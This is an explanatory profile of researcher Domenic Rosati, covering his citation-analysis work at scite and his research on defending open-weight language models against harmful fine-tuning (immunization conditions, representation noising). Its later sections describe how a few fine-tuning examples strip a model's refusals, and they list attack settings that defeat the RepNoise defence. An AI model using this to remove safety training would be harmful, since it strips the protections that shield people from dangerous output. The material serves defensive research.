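# Domenic Rosati: from citation analysis at scite to research on harmful fine-tuning at Dalhousie University

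## Education, posts and supervisors

Domenic Rosati is a computer science researcher and doctoral student at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. His best-known work is on language models, the systems behind chatbots, that anyone can download. He looks for ways to make these models hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) presented a new defence of this kind and proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo it and a broad class of other defences. Before starting his doctorate, Rosati earned a degree in history and a master's degree in library and information studies, taught high school computer science, and built machine-learning software at startups, including scite, whose citation index shows the text around each citation.

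### From history to information studies

The fullest account of this path in Rosati's own words is Dalhousie University's *Domenic Rosati*, an undated alumni profile from his time at scite. Asked whether his route had been circuitous or straightforward, he said it was both. He had worked with computers since high school. His degree before library school was in history, but he did most of the work for it by building models to analyse history. He does not describe the models, and neither the profile nor his website gives the university or year of the history degree.

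Rosati studied for the Master of Library and Information Studies (MLIS), a professional degree for librarians, archivists and other information workers, at Dalhousie's School of Information Management. In 2016, during his second year, the School chose him as the fourth recipient of the Dalhousie-Horrocks National Leadership Fund. The fund pays for a scholarship and a lecture series in honour of Norman Horrocks (1927–2010), a former director of the School who was active in library associations in five countries.

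Dalhousie University's announcement, *Domenic Rosati Chosen as the 2016 Recipient of the Dalhousie‑Horrocks National Leadership*, described a student with a background in computer science and history. His main interest was in how robust, scalable information systems could solve problems or open new ways of collecting and finding information. Rosati named the life cycle of digital records as the biggest issue for the field's future. He said the archivist's routine of acquiring, appraising, arranging and describing material was "still important to how I view designing information systems". He usually tested ideas by writing programs in JavaScript or Python.

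At the time, he also assessed the Dalhousie Archives' holdings of born-digital records, which never existed on paper, and tested a publishing platform called Gitbook. He worked with the Nova Scotia Archives to set up a web application where the public could transcribe documents. He was also working with the university's archives and a trade union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, to collect and preserve the union's records and make them available to readers.

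This is archival work that involves a good deal of programming. Machine learning does not appear in the 2016 announcement, only in the later profile, where Rosati recalls seeking out openings in machine learning and computer science during the master's "under the guise of information science". The two accounts are compatible, though Rosati gave the later one in hindsight.

Rosati graduated in 2017 and won the Louis Vagianos Medal, according to Librarianship.ca's *Congratulations to the 2017 Dalhousie MLIS and MIM Graduates and Award Winners* (2017). The medal goes to a graduating student who combines originality with practical thinking and has "the courage to seek solutions to professional problems outside the mainstream". Vagianos was the School's first director, in 1969–70, and also served as Dalhousie's University Librarian and Vice-President (Administration). A Dalhousie University post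 about the medal credits him with the original vision of the master's programme, which stressed systems thinking and the usefulness of information work in every kind of organisation.

Rosati was also one of five candidates that year for Beta Phi Mu, the international honour society for library and information students. Candidates needed a grade point average above 3.75, and a programme could nominate no more than a quarter of its graduating class.

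### Teaching, startups and scite

After graduating, Rosati worked on machine learning in startups. In the alumni profile he describes the job as taking a hard problem, reading the current research on it, building prototypes and models, and turning the result into a product customers can use. His example is software that writes descriptive summaries of video. He thought startups suit people who have no obvious career path elsewhere. He advised library students to expect most of their assumptions about a career to be wrong, and to follow an interest as far as it leads, even if that meant giving up other opportunities.

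His title at scite was Senior Research Scientist and Software Engineer. NISO's *Josh Nicholson*, a short biography of one of the company's founders, describes scite as a citation index that puts citations into context. The profile gives no start date for the job, and Rosati's website refers readers to LinkedIn for his history in industry. CSAuthors, a bibliographic database, credits him on its page *Domenic Rosati* with at least 20 papers between 2017 and 2024. One appeared in 2017, at a conference on the design of communication. The next are from 2021 and include the journal article that introduced scite's index, so he was working on scite by then at the latest. It is unclear when he left the company, or whether he kept a role there during the doctorate. The database lists scite as his current affiliation and Dalhousie as a former one, which cannot be right for the years since 2023.

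Rosati writes on his website that he taught high-school computer science for four years, but doesn't say where or when. He dates his startup work from his graduation, so he taught either before then or alongside the startups. He keeps a collection of course notes and lectures, and writes of the unmatched pleasure of getting a newcomer to grasp the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The courses he would like to teach include AI safety, statistical learning theory, the history of artificial intelligence and research methods.

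Posting as domenicrosati on LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place, Rosati argued that people underrate the formal study of research methods. A textbook will explain ideas such as construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. He wrote that many researchers learn such ideas only by trial and error, through rejected papers and embarrassment.

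Other comments under the same name give some idea of how a specialist in scientific text came to work on safety. In one, which cites research from 2022, he asked the makers of Elicit, an AI research assistant, how they dealt with invented or misread facts, such as a wrongly extracted figure shown to a biomedical user. He suspected that models would need to criticise their own output, since models that quote supporting evidence still make factual errors. In a different comment, he agreed with another writer about the limits of "unlearning", the attempt to delete knowledge from a trained model. He wondered whether "preventing learning", a phrase that fairly describes his later research, might get around those limits.

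### The doctorate

Rosati began his doctorate in 2023. The only source for the year is Dalhousie University's *People* page, which lists him as a PhD student from 2023 to the present, with Hassan Sajjad as co-advisor. His own website names two supervisors, Sajjad and Frank Rudzicz.

Sajjad is an associate professor in the Faculty of Computer Science and directs the HyperMatrix group. He works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Earlier in his career he worked on machine translation, especially for languages with little training text or complicated word forms. Sajjad reports that his team's system had translated 950 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by July 2020, and that Al Jazeera, the BBC and the German broadcaster DW had used it. More recently he has studied the inner workings of language models. Several of his talks from 2024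 and 2025 were about exploring "latent space", the internal numerical representations that a model computes between input and output, with the aim of making models safer and easier to explain. The 2024 defence for which Rosati first became known alters those representations. Sajjad also lists the safety of open-weight models among his group's topics, along with interpretability and model editing.

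Rudzicz is a professor in the same faculty, with a doctorate from the University of Toronto and a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering from McGill. His work is further from Rosati's subject, as most of it applies machine learning to health care, often through speech and language. Vector Institute's *Frank Rudzicz* also lists safety among his fields and mentions several health companies he co-founded, including WinterLight Labs. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and in March 2025 Dalhousie made him a Killam Memorial Chair, an honour for its most distinguished academics. He directs the Atlantic AI Institute and is using the Killam chair to build a research hub at Dalhousie with ties to the province's health system, according to the institute's *Frank Rudzicz named Killam Memorial Chair in AI and Health* (2025).

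Sajjad's published interests are the closer of the two supervisors' to Rosati's subject, but both supervisors co-authored the 2024 defence paper and his 2026 work. Subhabrata Majumdar of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore has also been a co-author since 2024, including on the 2026 work.

Most of the money for the research has come from Canadian institutions. In the February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues thanked the Killam Foundation, the Vector Institute and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC) for funding. NSERC, a federal agency, is the largest source of research money for Rosati's faculty, providing 37% of the total according to Dalhousie University's *Faculty of Computer Science 2025 Research Report* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, granted computing time.

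The latest evidence of Rosati's position is an October 2026 paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which lists his affiliations as Dalhousie and the Vector Institute, a centre for AI research in Toronto. His contact address is still at Dalhousie. His link to Vector is probably through Rudzicz, who is on its faculty; Sajjad lists only Dalhousie. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Rosati had defended his thesis or taken a new post.

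### Retraining a released model

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. This training is expensive, but developers can usually change what a finished model does by training it further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. For example, a dental clinic could fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand old messages and replies so that it answers new messages much as the receptionist does. If the clinic downloads the model to do this, it is using an open-weight model, one whose weights are available for anyone to run and retrain. Outside researchers can study such a model, and small organisations can adapt it without asking permission. Before release, developers normally add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for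 help in making a weapon. But the refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, so someone can remove them by using the same software to fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests and obliging answers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for this and close the customer's account. With an open-weight model, the retraining happens on the user's own machine, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights before they are published, and Rosati and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no known method could definitively prevent such retraining.

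## Research on citations, scientific text and model editing

### How scite labels a citation

An ordinary citation index counts the later papers that cite a given paper, whether they confirmed its result or failed to reproduce it. scite therefore shows the context of each citation and labels its function, and calls the result a smart citation. Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021), including Rosati, described scite in the journal *Quantitative Science Studies*.

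The process needs the full text of articles, since a reference list doesn't show why an author cited something. Software finds each citation in the text and copies the sentence containing it, along with the surrounding text. It matches the citation to an entry in the reference list, and the entry to the published paper, so the index can list the passage under the paper it cites. A deep-learning model trained on examples labelled by human annotators then labels the passage as supporting, contrasting or mentioning the cited work. By 2021 the company had analysed more than 25 million articles and held over 880 million labelled citation statements.

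The label depends on whether the citing authors bring evidence of their own. Two of the paper's example sentences, reprinted in *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025), cite the same brain-imaging studies of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. One calls the amygdala a key structure for interpreting and responding to emotion and cites the studies as background, so its label is "mentioning". The other reports "no group differences in amygdala activation", in contrast to the earlier studies of anxious adults. Its label is "contrasting" because it signals a disagreement and gives the new result behind it. If the citing authors had found the difference and written that it agreed with the earlier work, the label would be "supporting".

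A citation's tone does not affect its label. A sentence about the "now-discredited" article linking vaccines to autism is only a mention, because the citing paper contains no new data on vaccines. The phrase "consistent with these findings" is also not enough for a supporting label if it only connects two older studies.

Rosati studied the language of these labels in *Citations are not opinions* (2021). Earlier researchers had often chosen linguistic features they expected to matter, then tested how well a classifier did with them. Rosati started from the citations, two million for each label, and looked for the words that typically occur near each kind. (The contrasting label was then called "disputing".) The positive or negative tone of those words had almost no connection with the label. Rosati concluded that citing is a way of comparing claims, not of expressing approval. This is a sensible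 view of citation, but the data could hardly have provided strong evidence against it, because scite had already sorted the citations by a rule that deliberately ignores tone.

### The dispute over accuracy

Contrasting citations are rare. Rife and colleagues counted 6.4 million in the database, under 1% even of the 2021 total. With classes this unequal, a program that labelled everything as mentioning would be right most of the time but useless. Better measures are precision, the share of a program's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the true cases it finds. The F-measure, or F1, combines the two.

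In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (2023), the librarians Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown reported an outside test of scite. They used 324 citations of retracted papers from systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. Scite had classified 98 of these citations, labelling 2 as supporting, 96 as mentioning and none as contrasting. The librarians classified the same 98 as 42 supporting, 39 mentioning and 17 contrasting. Scite's F-measures for the three labels ranged from 0.0 to 0.58. The published figures imply that scite and the librarians agreed on 41 of the 98 citations, 39 of which were mentions.

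Rosati and three colleagues from scite replied that the librarians had defined a supporting citation differently from scite. By their reading, the librarians counted a citation as supporting if the review used a retracted paper without criticising it or noting the retraction, whereas scite requires the citing paper to present evidence for or against a claim. All four disclosed that they worked for Research Solutions, scite's owner, and held shares in it. Rosati signed as both the company's head of AI and a doctoral candidate.

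In *Authors' Reply to Rife et al*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025) accepted that retracted papers in systematic reviews are an unusual sample, but disputed the account of their method. They had classed a citation as "supporting" when a review assessed a study's quality and then used its data, which is surely one way for later research to evaluate a claim. They also found that Rosati and his co-authors had mixed up the citing paper and the retracted one in one example and, in another, had treated a 2014 paper as retracted when the retraction applied to a 2013 paper with nearly the same title. The librarians also wrongly wrote that they had classed most of their citations as "mentioning", when the figure was 39 of 98.

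Rosati and his co-authors have a good case on the definitions. The test can't establish how often scite breaks its own rule, though their reply offered no new measurement of that either. The librarians' result still matters to anyone using the index. A review may pool a trial's data into its main finding but cite the trial in a neutral sentence. "Mentioning" is then the correct label under scite's rule, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that the trial played little part in the review.

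Other research has since used the same three labels with different meanings. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a study of citations in papers on language processing, uses a general-purpose language model to assign the labels from a short written instruction. Its "supporting" label covers any cited method in line with the citing paper's approach, and its "contrasting" label includes baselines that the citing paper improves on. scite would classify many of these citations as mentions, so its counts aren't comparable with the study's.

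### Retractions and machine-written text

The mix-up over the 2013 and 2014 papers is easy to make, because journals publish a retraction as a separate notice that a reader who finds the original paper may never see. Uppala, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *Title detection*, proposed a way to find such notices automatically from their titles. The notice for the 2013 paper shows why this can work, since its title begins "Author-Initiated Retraction" and then names the retracted article. But relying on titles is also risky, as the corrected version of the paper had almost the same title. According to Price (2022), in *scite Introduces a “New, Open System for the Automated Detection of Retractions”*, scite released the method as an open system that also covers corrections, errata and comments.

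In 2022, publishers also worried that authors would submit papers written by machines. Existing detectors performed very well on their own test data. For *SynSciPass*, Rosati (2022) trained one on DAGPap22, a dataset for detecting generated academic text, and it reached an F1 of 99.6 out of 100. But a detector that only separates human from machine text will also flag a paper that a researcher wrote in Spanish and translated with software. Rosati considered this a legitimate use and feared that false alarms would harm authors who already found it hard to publish in English.

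To test this, he took 1,000 scientific passages that people had written in both English and Spanish. He used the English versions as the human examples and Google Translate's English translations of the Spanish versions as the machine examples. On these 2,000 passages, the detector's F1 fell to 52.0. Its precision was 49.6%, no better than random guessing, since half the passages were machine-translated.

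Rosati then built a dataset of 110,474 passages, about 90% of them human-written. The rest were labelled by the type of tool that produced them: free text generation, paraphrasing or translation. An editor who learned that a passage was probably translated could check the translation instead of suspecting fraud. A detector trained on this dataset recognised the type of tool almost perfectly on held-out passages, but it did badly with unfamiliar tools. When Rosati removed passages by the text generator BLOOM from the training data, the detector's F1 score on BLOOM's text dropped from 96.3 to 28.0.

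He also reported that the new detector was more robust on the translated passages, but its F1 of 65.6 was below the 66.7 that a program would score on an evenly split test by labelling every passage machine-made. Recall rose to 94.5%, but precision stayed at 50.2%, which means that the detector also flagged about 94% of the human-written passages. The old detector had flagged only about half of them. Rosati still rightly concluded that such detectors were far from ready for safe use by publishers, and he doubted that anyone could collect examples from every tool that authors might use.

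### From scientific text to language models

The next group of papers is about whether a language model's output can be trusted. In *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022) had medicine and science in mind, as Rosati did when asking the makers of Elicit about wrongly extracted figures. They worked with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. These categories are similar to scite's three labels. Most systems that checked answers this way looked only for support, so they treated an answer the text contradicts the same as one it doesn't address.

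In their method, a question-answering model proposes answers and gives each a confidence score. Another model rewrites the question and each answer as a statement, such as "The most abundant metal in the Earth crust is copper". A third model scores how strongly the source text supports or contradicts the statement. Finally, a simple statistical formula, fitted on 100 examples, weighs the scores and picks an answer.

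They tested it on 16 datasets. On the nine multiple-choice sets, the answering model alone averaged 84.08% accuracy. Adding both support and contradiction raised this to 84.57%, so the improvement claimed in the title is about half a percentage point. Contradiction alone added as much as support alone (84.33% against 84.31%). In a second test, the system answered only the 20% of questions on which its confidence was highest. Confidence plus contradiction did best, at 97.57% against 97.45% for confidence alone, but that whole margin comes from one dataset. On the other eight, the average was slightly lower with contradiction. Safety is a better argument for using contradictions, since in medicine it is useful to know that a source refutes an answer even when no source confirms one.

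Rosati also co-wrote a 2023 study of self-consistency, which tested OpenAI's models on questions with more than one correct answer, such as how an ambiguous number sequence continues. On average, the models were self-consistent 67% to 82% of the time. A 2025 paper that Rosati co-wrote examined position bias in summaries, where a model gives a passage more or less weight based on its position in the document.

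### Testing edited models on longer text

Model editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A developer might do this when a country elects a new president. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to the model's weights that makes the new fact the likely answer. MEND uses a second network trained to make such changes. Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact but limits how far the weights can move. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt.

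Researchers usually judged these methods by the first few words an edited model wrote after a prompt. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they would give the model the start of a sentence about the tower's location and check whether it continued with "Rome". They also tried paraphrases, checked that unrelated facts had not changed, and looked for consequences that should follow from the edit. These tests all used short outputs, although people mostly use language models to write paragraphs. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, including Sajjad and Rudzicz, examined paragraph-length text from edited models.

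The team had each edited model write one short article about the subject of the edit, such as the Eiffel Tower, and another about something closely tied to it, such as the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. If the edit moves the tower to Rome, an article that puts it in a Paris park contradicts the edit. The team used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find these pairs and made more than 7,000 sets of prompts.

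Student volunteers then rated articles for 12 edits on a seven-point scale. The articles came from an unedited model, a model edited with ROME, and the researchers, who wrote theirs as if the edit were true. The researchers' articles scored highest. The ROME-edited model's articles scored lower than the unedited model's on most qualities other than reflecting the edit and staying on topic.

Twelve edits are too few for comparing many methods. The team therefore had GPT-4 fill in the same survey for other articles, trained a smaller model on its 7,164 ratings, and checked that model against the students' ratings. With it they scored 300 edits for each method. These are the average scores for Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version), where 7 is best:

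| Method | New fact appears | Other facts stay right | The two articles agree | Reads naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The first two columns of scores are for the article about the edited subject. ROME and MEMIT were best at getting the new fact into the text, but they also damaged the facts around it, a problem Rosati and colleagues called factual drift. The researchers singled out these two methods for it, but fine-tuning caused nearly as much drift on this model. IKE kept the other facts almost intact but was somewhat less successful at making the edit.

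In one article, an edited model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod, then in the next sentence that Apple did. Another model, edited to say that the French writer Paul Guimard was born in Russia, made up a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s. An edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney also changed its members and style of music. In some articles, one name gradually changed into another.

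Scores on the short tests barely predicted this. A correlation of 1 would mean that the short and long tests ranked edits identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.17 for whether the new fact appeared, and between −0.08 and 0.05 for whether other facts stayed the same and the text was consistent with itself.

Some of that gap may be noise, because the students often disagreed with one another and inconsistent ratings tend to correlate weakly with other measures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the survey reached 0.30, and only 0.348 after the team replaced the poorest responses. The evidence for factual drift is firmer because it also rests on a simpler task. Four of the authors judged whether an article supported a given statement, contradicted it or did neither, and they agreed much better (0.63 to 0.65). A classifier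 trained on their judgements found the same drift in ROME and MEMIT.

The team also noticed a problem with Counterfact, a standard dataset in the field and one of the two they used. Edits are supposed to replace facts the model has learned, but only 8% of Counterfact edits did so for GPT-J, an older open model, and 18% for Llama 2. Most of the others inserted a fact where the model had not learned the true one, which was slightly easier.

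All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores are now of historical interest. Later work has supported the criticism of short tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) traced part of the problem to how researchers ran the tests. As the model answered, they usually fed it the correct preceding words, then cut its answer to the length of the correct one. Both steps leak information that a real user's question would not contain. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added tests that the field had left out, such as negated questions, and found that even leading methods often succeeded through shortcuts, without the model learning what the new fact meant.

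## Immunization conditions and representation noising

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with most harmful requests. Ten examples were also enough for Llama-2-Chat, Meta's open-weight chat model. The researchers explained in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) that the retrained model would answer requests for bomb-making instructions or malware, although they had never trained it on either. They concluded that fine-tuning had only removed its refusals, without teaching it anything new. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened safety training, though not as much.

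### From control symmetry to TTDA

Rosati came to this problem through model editing and through steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. He proposed a project on both for the 2024 AI Safety Camp, where volunteers form small teams to do safety research. In a post explaining the project, *Control Symmetry*, he pointed to a steering method that could make a model either less or more inclined to seek power. He used the term control symmetry for the degree to which a method for controlling an AI towards one end works equally well towards the opposite end. If most safety methods are symmetric, safety researchers are also producing tools for people who want harmful models.

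The project plan, *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, gives an example from model editing. Counterfact, the dataset that Rosati also used to test edited models, measures success by how well an edit replaces a true fact with a false one. Rosati wanted methods that would work only in the safe direction, but he doubted they were possible ("Not convinced? Neither are we") and called building one the "moonshot" part of the plan. A commenter on his post was also doubtful, arguing that almost any technique for making an AI nice to humans could make it nice to man-eating tigers.

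The plan included an idea to "inoculate" a model's weights against harmful changes, which the team later developed for fine-tuning instead of editing or steering. They had evidence that harmful fine-tuning was already happening. For *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (February 2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, and found 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many were for role-play or fiction, and none was explicitly for fraud or other crimes. Some of the models' makers had used a standard method for teaching models to prefer good answers but swapped the good and bad answers, an example of control symmetry.

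Rosati named the wider research programme training-time domain authorization (TTDA). It aims to make it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model towards a specified kind of behaviour, which he called a domain. Ordinary safety training only affects how a model behaves in use. Rosati and colleagues' main argument for TTDA is that however safe a model is in use, "if its safety guards can easily be removed the model is fundamentally unsafe". Rosati also accepts that a model isn't safe if it resists retraining but is easy to trick into harmful answers. The argument for TTDA is convincing for a model that contains dangerous knowledge, but it matters less if the model contains nothing an attacker could use.

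The formal version starts with a set of examples of the forbidden domain, D. A loss function, L(θ), measures how badly a model with weights θ imitates those examples, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The defender chooses the released weights to make this as hard as possible, ideally so that training never brings the loss below a threshold fixed in advance. The defender cannot intervene after the model is released or stolen. Rosati credited earlier work by Henderson and colleagues on "self-destructing" models with introducing his group to the problem. That work dealt with classifying text rather than generating it.

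### The four conditions

Rosati and colleagues published the immunization paper in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They assume an attacker who has the model's weights and enough harmful data but cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, such as the score from an automatic classifier, and the highest acceptable score. The researchers call a model immunized if it meets four conditions.

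Resistance can be strong or weak. A strongly resistant model stays within the threshold however long the attacker trains it. With weak resistance, the attacker can pass the threshold, but only after a minimum number of training steps, which the defender tries to make impractically large. Rosati and colleagues expected that strong resistance would need a mathematical proof.

Stability means the defended model is about as good at harmless tasks as the original. Generalization means the defence also works against harmful examples the defender did not have. These may come from the same domain as the defender's examples or, in a harder test, from a different one. For example, a defence built with toxic text may be tested against an attack that uses harmful questions and answers.

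Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks, with similar results in a similar number of steps. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. But Rosati and colleagues feared that without it, people would remove the defence to do ordinary work.

A defence can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 and sets the threshold at 0.2. Harmful fine-tuning takes the undefended model past 0.2 in 50 steps and the defended model in 5,000. An attacker who can pay for only 2,000 steps fails, so the defence has weak resistance against that attacker. It does not have strong resistance, because an attacker who can pay for 5,000 steps succeeds. The defence lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test from 62% to 61%, so the model is stable.

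The developer built this defence using questions about theft. An attack using new questions about theft takes 4,800 steps, but one using racist abuse takes only 60, so the defence generalizes within its domain but not beyond it. Training the model to answer messages from a dental clinic's patients takes 300 steps without the defence and 6,000 with it. The defence therefore fails on trainability, and the clinic has a good reason to look for an undefended copy.

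Rosati and colleagues found similarly mixed results in a small demonstration. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to be bad at predicting harmful answers, then attacked it with 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning. Its harmfulness afterwards was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. However, the model had stopped producing sensible text. When asked about clogging someone's toilet, it wrote strings of unconnected words. It also could not learn a harmless task. They presented this as an example of how to measure the conditions and considered it too weak to establish either kind of resistance.

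### How representation noising works

In *Representation noising prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence meant to satisfy all four conditions. Jan Wehner, Kai Williams, Łukasz Bartoszcze and Rosati's supervisors, Sajjad and Rudzicz, co-authored both papers with him. David Atanasov, Robie Gonzales, Subhabrata Majumdar and Carsten Maple joined them for this one.

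A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the model they used most. For each word or piece of a word, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. Earlier studies had found that safety training leaves the representations behind harmful answers largely intact and teaches the model to avoid using them. An attacker then only has to reverse that avoidance, which would explain why ten examples can be enough. Representation noising, or RepNoise, is an attempt to remove the harmful information from the representations, so that the attacker has to teach it to the model again.

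The defender needs pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one harmful and one safe. For example, one question in the data asks for tips on picking pockets. The harmful answer begins to list some, and the safe answer declines and explains why. RepNoise trains the model on 10,000 such pairs to minimise this loss:

loss = stability + α × noise − β × ascent

The stability term is the model's ordinary prediction error on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the refusals and the model's ability to write.

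The ascent term is the prediction error on the harmful answers. The formula subtracts this error, so training makes the model worse at predicting those answers. RepNoise calculates the error at every layer by feeding each layer's output directly into the part of the model that chooses words. It also takes the logarithm of the error, which could otherwise grow large enough to outweigh the other terms.

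The noise term measures how different the representations of harmful answers are from random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Reducing it makes those representations look more like noise. α and β set the strength of the noise and ascent terms. RepNoise leaves the question out of both terms because the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

The noise term is included because a model can become bad at writing harmful answers without losing the information behind them. The model's output can't contain more information about the input than its representations do, so removing information from the representations also removes it from the output. But if only the last few layers change, the output may be useless while the earlier layers still hold everything an attacker needs.

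Rosati and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that this makes harmful training less likely to succeed. They used a formula for the probability that training leads from one set of weights to another. It multiplies a factor for the difference in loss by a factor for how easily training can get from one set to the other. According to their theorem, this probability is lowest for the weights whose representations carry the least information about harmful text.

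The proof depends on a simplified formula that ignores the randomness of training and sets another term to zero. It also seems to contain a sign error, because the first factor as printed gets larger when the released model is worse at harmful text, and the argument needs it to get smaller. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the method but does not guarantee that it works. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues acknowledged in *Representation Noising*, their slides for the December 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that RepNoise does not minimise the probability optimally and needs experimental testing.

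### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse and violent crime. The attacks used 1,000 or 10,000 examples and three learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) A classifier then scored the model's answers to new harmful questions from 0, harmless, to 1. These are some of the average scores:

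| Defence | Before attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | Highest rate, 1,000 examples | Highest rate, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
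| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Additional safety training didn't help. Security Vectors, an earlier defence by other researchers, did well against the weaker attacks, but it only works if the defender controls the fine-tuning. RepNoise was the only defence that held up against every attack in this set. The immunization paper recommends that an attacked model should be no more harmful than the original was before the attack, which here meant a harmfulness of at most 0.05, and RepNoise fell slightly short of this.

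Rosati and colleagues found similar resistance in a larger Llama 2 model and in four of Alibaba's Qwen models, with no score above 0.12. But some of the lowest scores came from models that no longer wrote coherent text. One Qwen model, asked about stealing corn from the roadside, answered that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The classifier counts such an answer as harmless, so a low score can mean either that the model refused or that it no longer worked.

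RepNoise lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most two percentage points. A separate test used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about the definition of a bomb. The original model answered 88% of these fully and the defended model 71%. Rosati and colleagues called the increase in refusals small, but it is a noticeable loss for ordinary users that the standard tests did not detect.

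The results for trainability were better. The team fine-tuned both models on five harmless tasks, such as turning a description of a video game into a structured record, and the two performed almost identically. When the team then attacked the defended models again, harmfulness stayed at 0.08 or below in four of the five but reached 0.27 in the one trained on news articles. Harmless fine-tuning may therefore weaken the defence.

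In the main experiments, the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker, which is the best case for a defence. The team therefore also built the defence without whole categories of harm, such as crime or violence, and then attacked with those categories. Scores stayed at or below 0.14, against 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model, so RepNoise evidently generalizes within BeaverTails.

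### Does it remove the information?

The best evidence that RepNoise works deep inside the model comes from an experiment in which the team froze some layers while applying the defence. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made little difference, but when they froze the first ten or so, the defence failed completely, with harmfulness scores of 0.72 or 0.73 after every attack. Both the noise and ascent terms were also necessary. The strongest attack in the main experiments raised harmfulness to 0.71 when the noise term was removed, and even the weakest attack succeeded without the ascent term.

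It is less clear that the defence works by removing information. To test this, the team trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's representations whether a text was harmful. The classifiers did significantly worse on an early version of RepNoise with β set to 4. On the version behind the main results, where β was 0.001, their accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the undefended model, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet this version resisted attacks much better, with the strongest attack reaching 0.12, compared with 0.65 when β was 4. The version that had visibly lost more information was therefore the worse defence. This does not refute the explanation, because detecting harmful text and writing it may require different information.

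### Limits that Rosati and colleagues reported

RepNoise depends heavily on its settings. Doubling the learning rate used to apply the defence, from 0.00002 to 0.00004, raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74. Going through the defence data twice instead of once raised it to 0.78, and changing β from 0.001 to 0.01 raised it to 0.38. The paper attaches β to the ascent term in its main formula but to the noise term in its algorithm, which matters to anyone repeating the work.

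The results depend even on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. All the main results use seed 42. With seed 7, the strongest attack reached 0.75. For seed 17, the paper's text reports an unusually strong defence, but one of its tables reports a failed one. Because of this sensitivity, Rosati and colleagues did not average their results over several seeds, so the main table shows what RepNoise can do with well-chosen settings rather than what a developer should expect from a single attempt.

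Stronger attacks also succeed. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate about four times the highest in the main experiments, harmfulness reached 0.74. A second pass through the same examples could also be enough for an attack to succeed. Rosati and colleagues estimated that the main attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes and cost at most $1.40 in rented computing. Rosati later agreed in a forum discussion that the attacks in the paper were very small.

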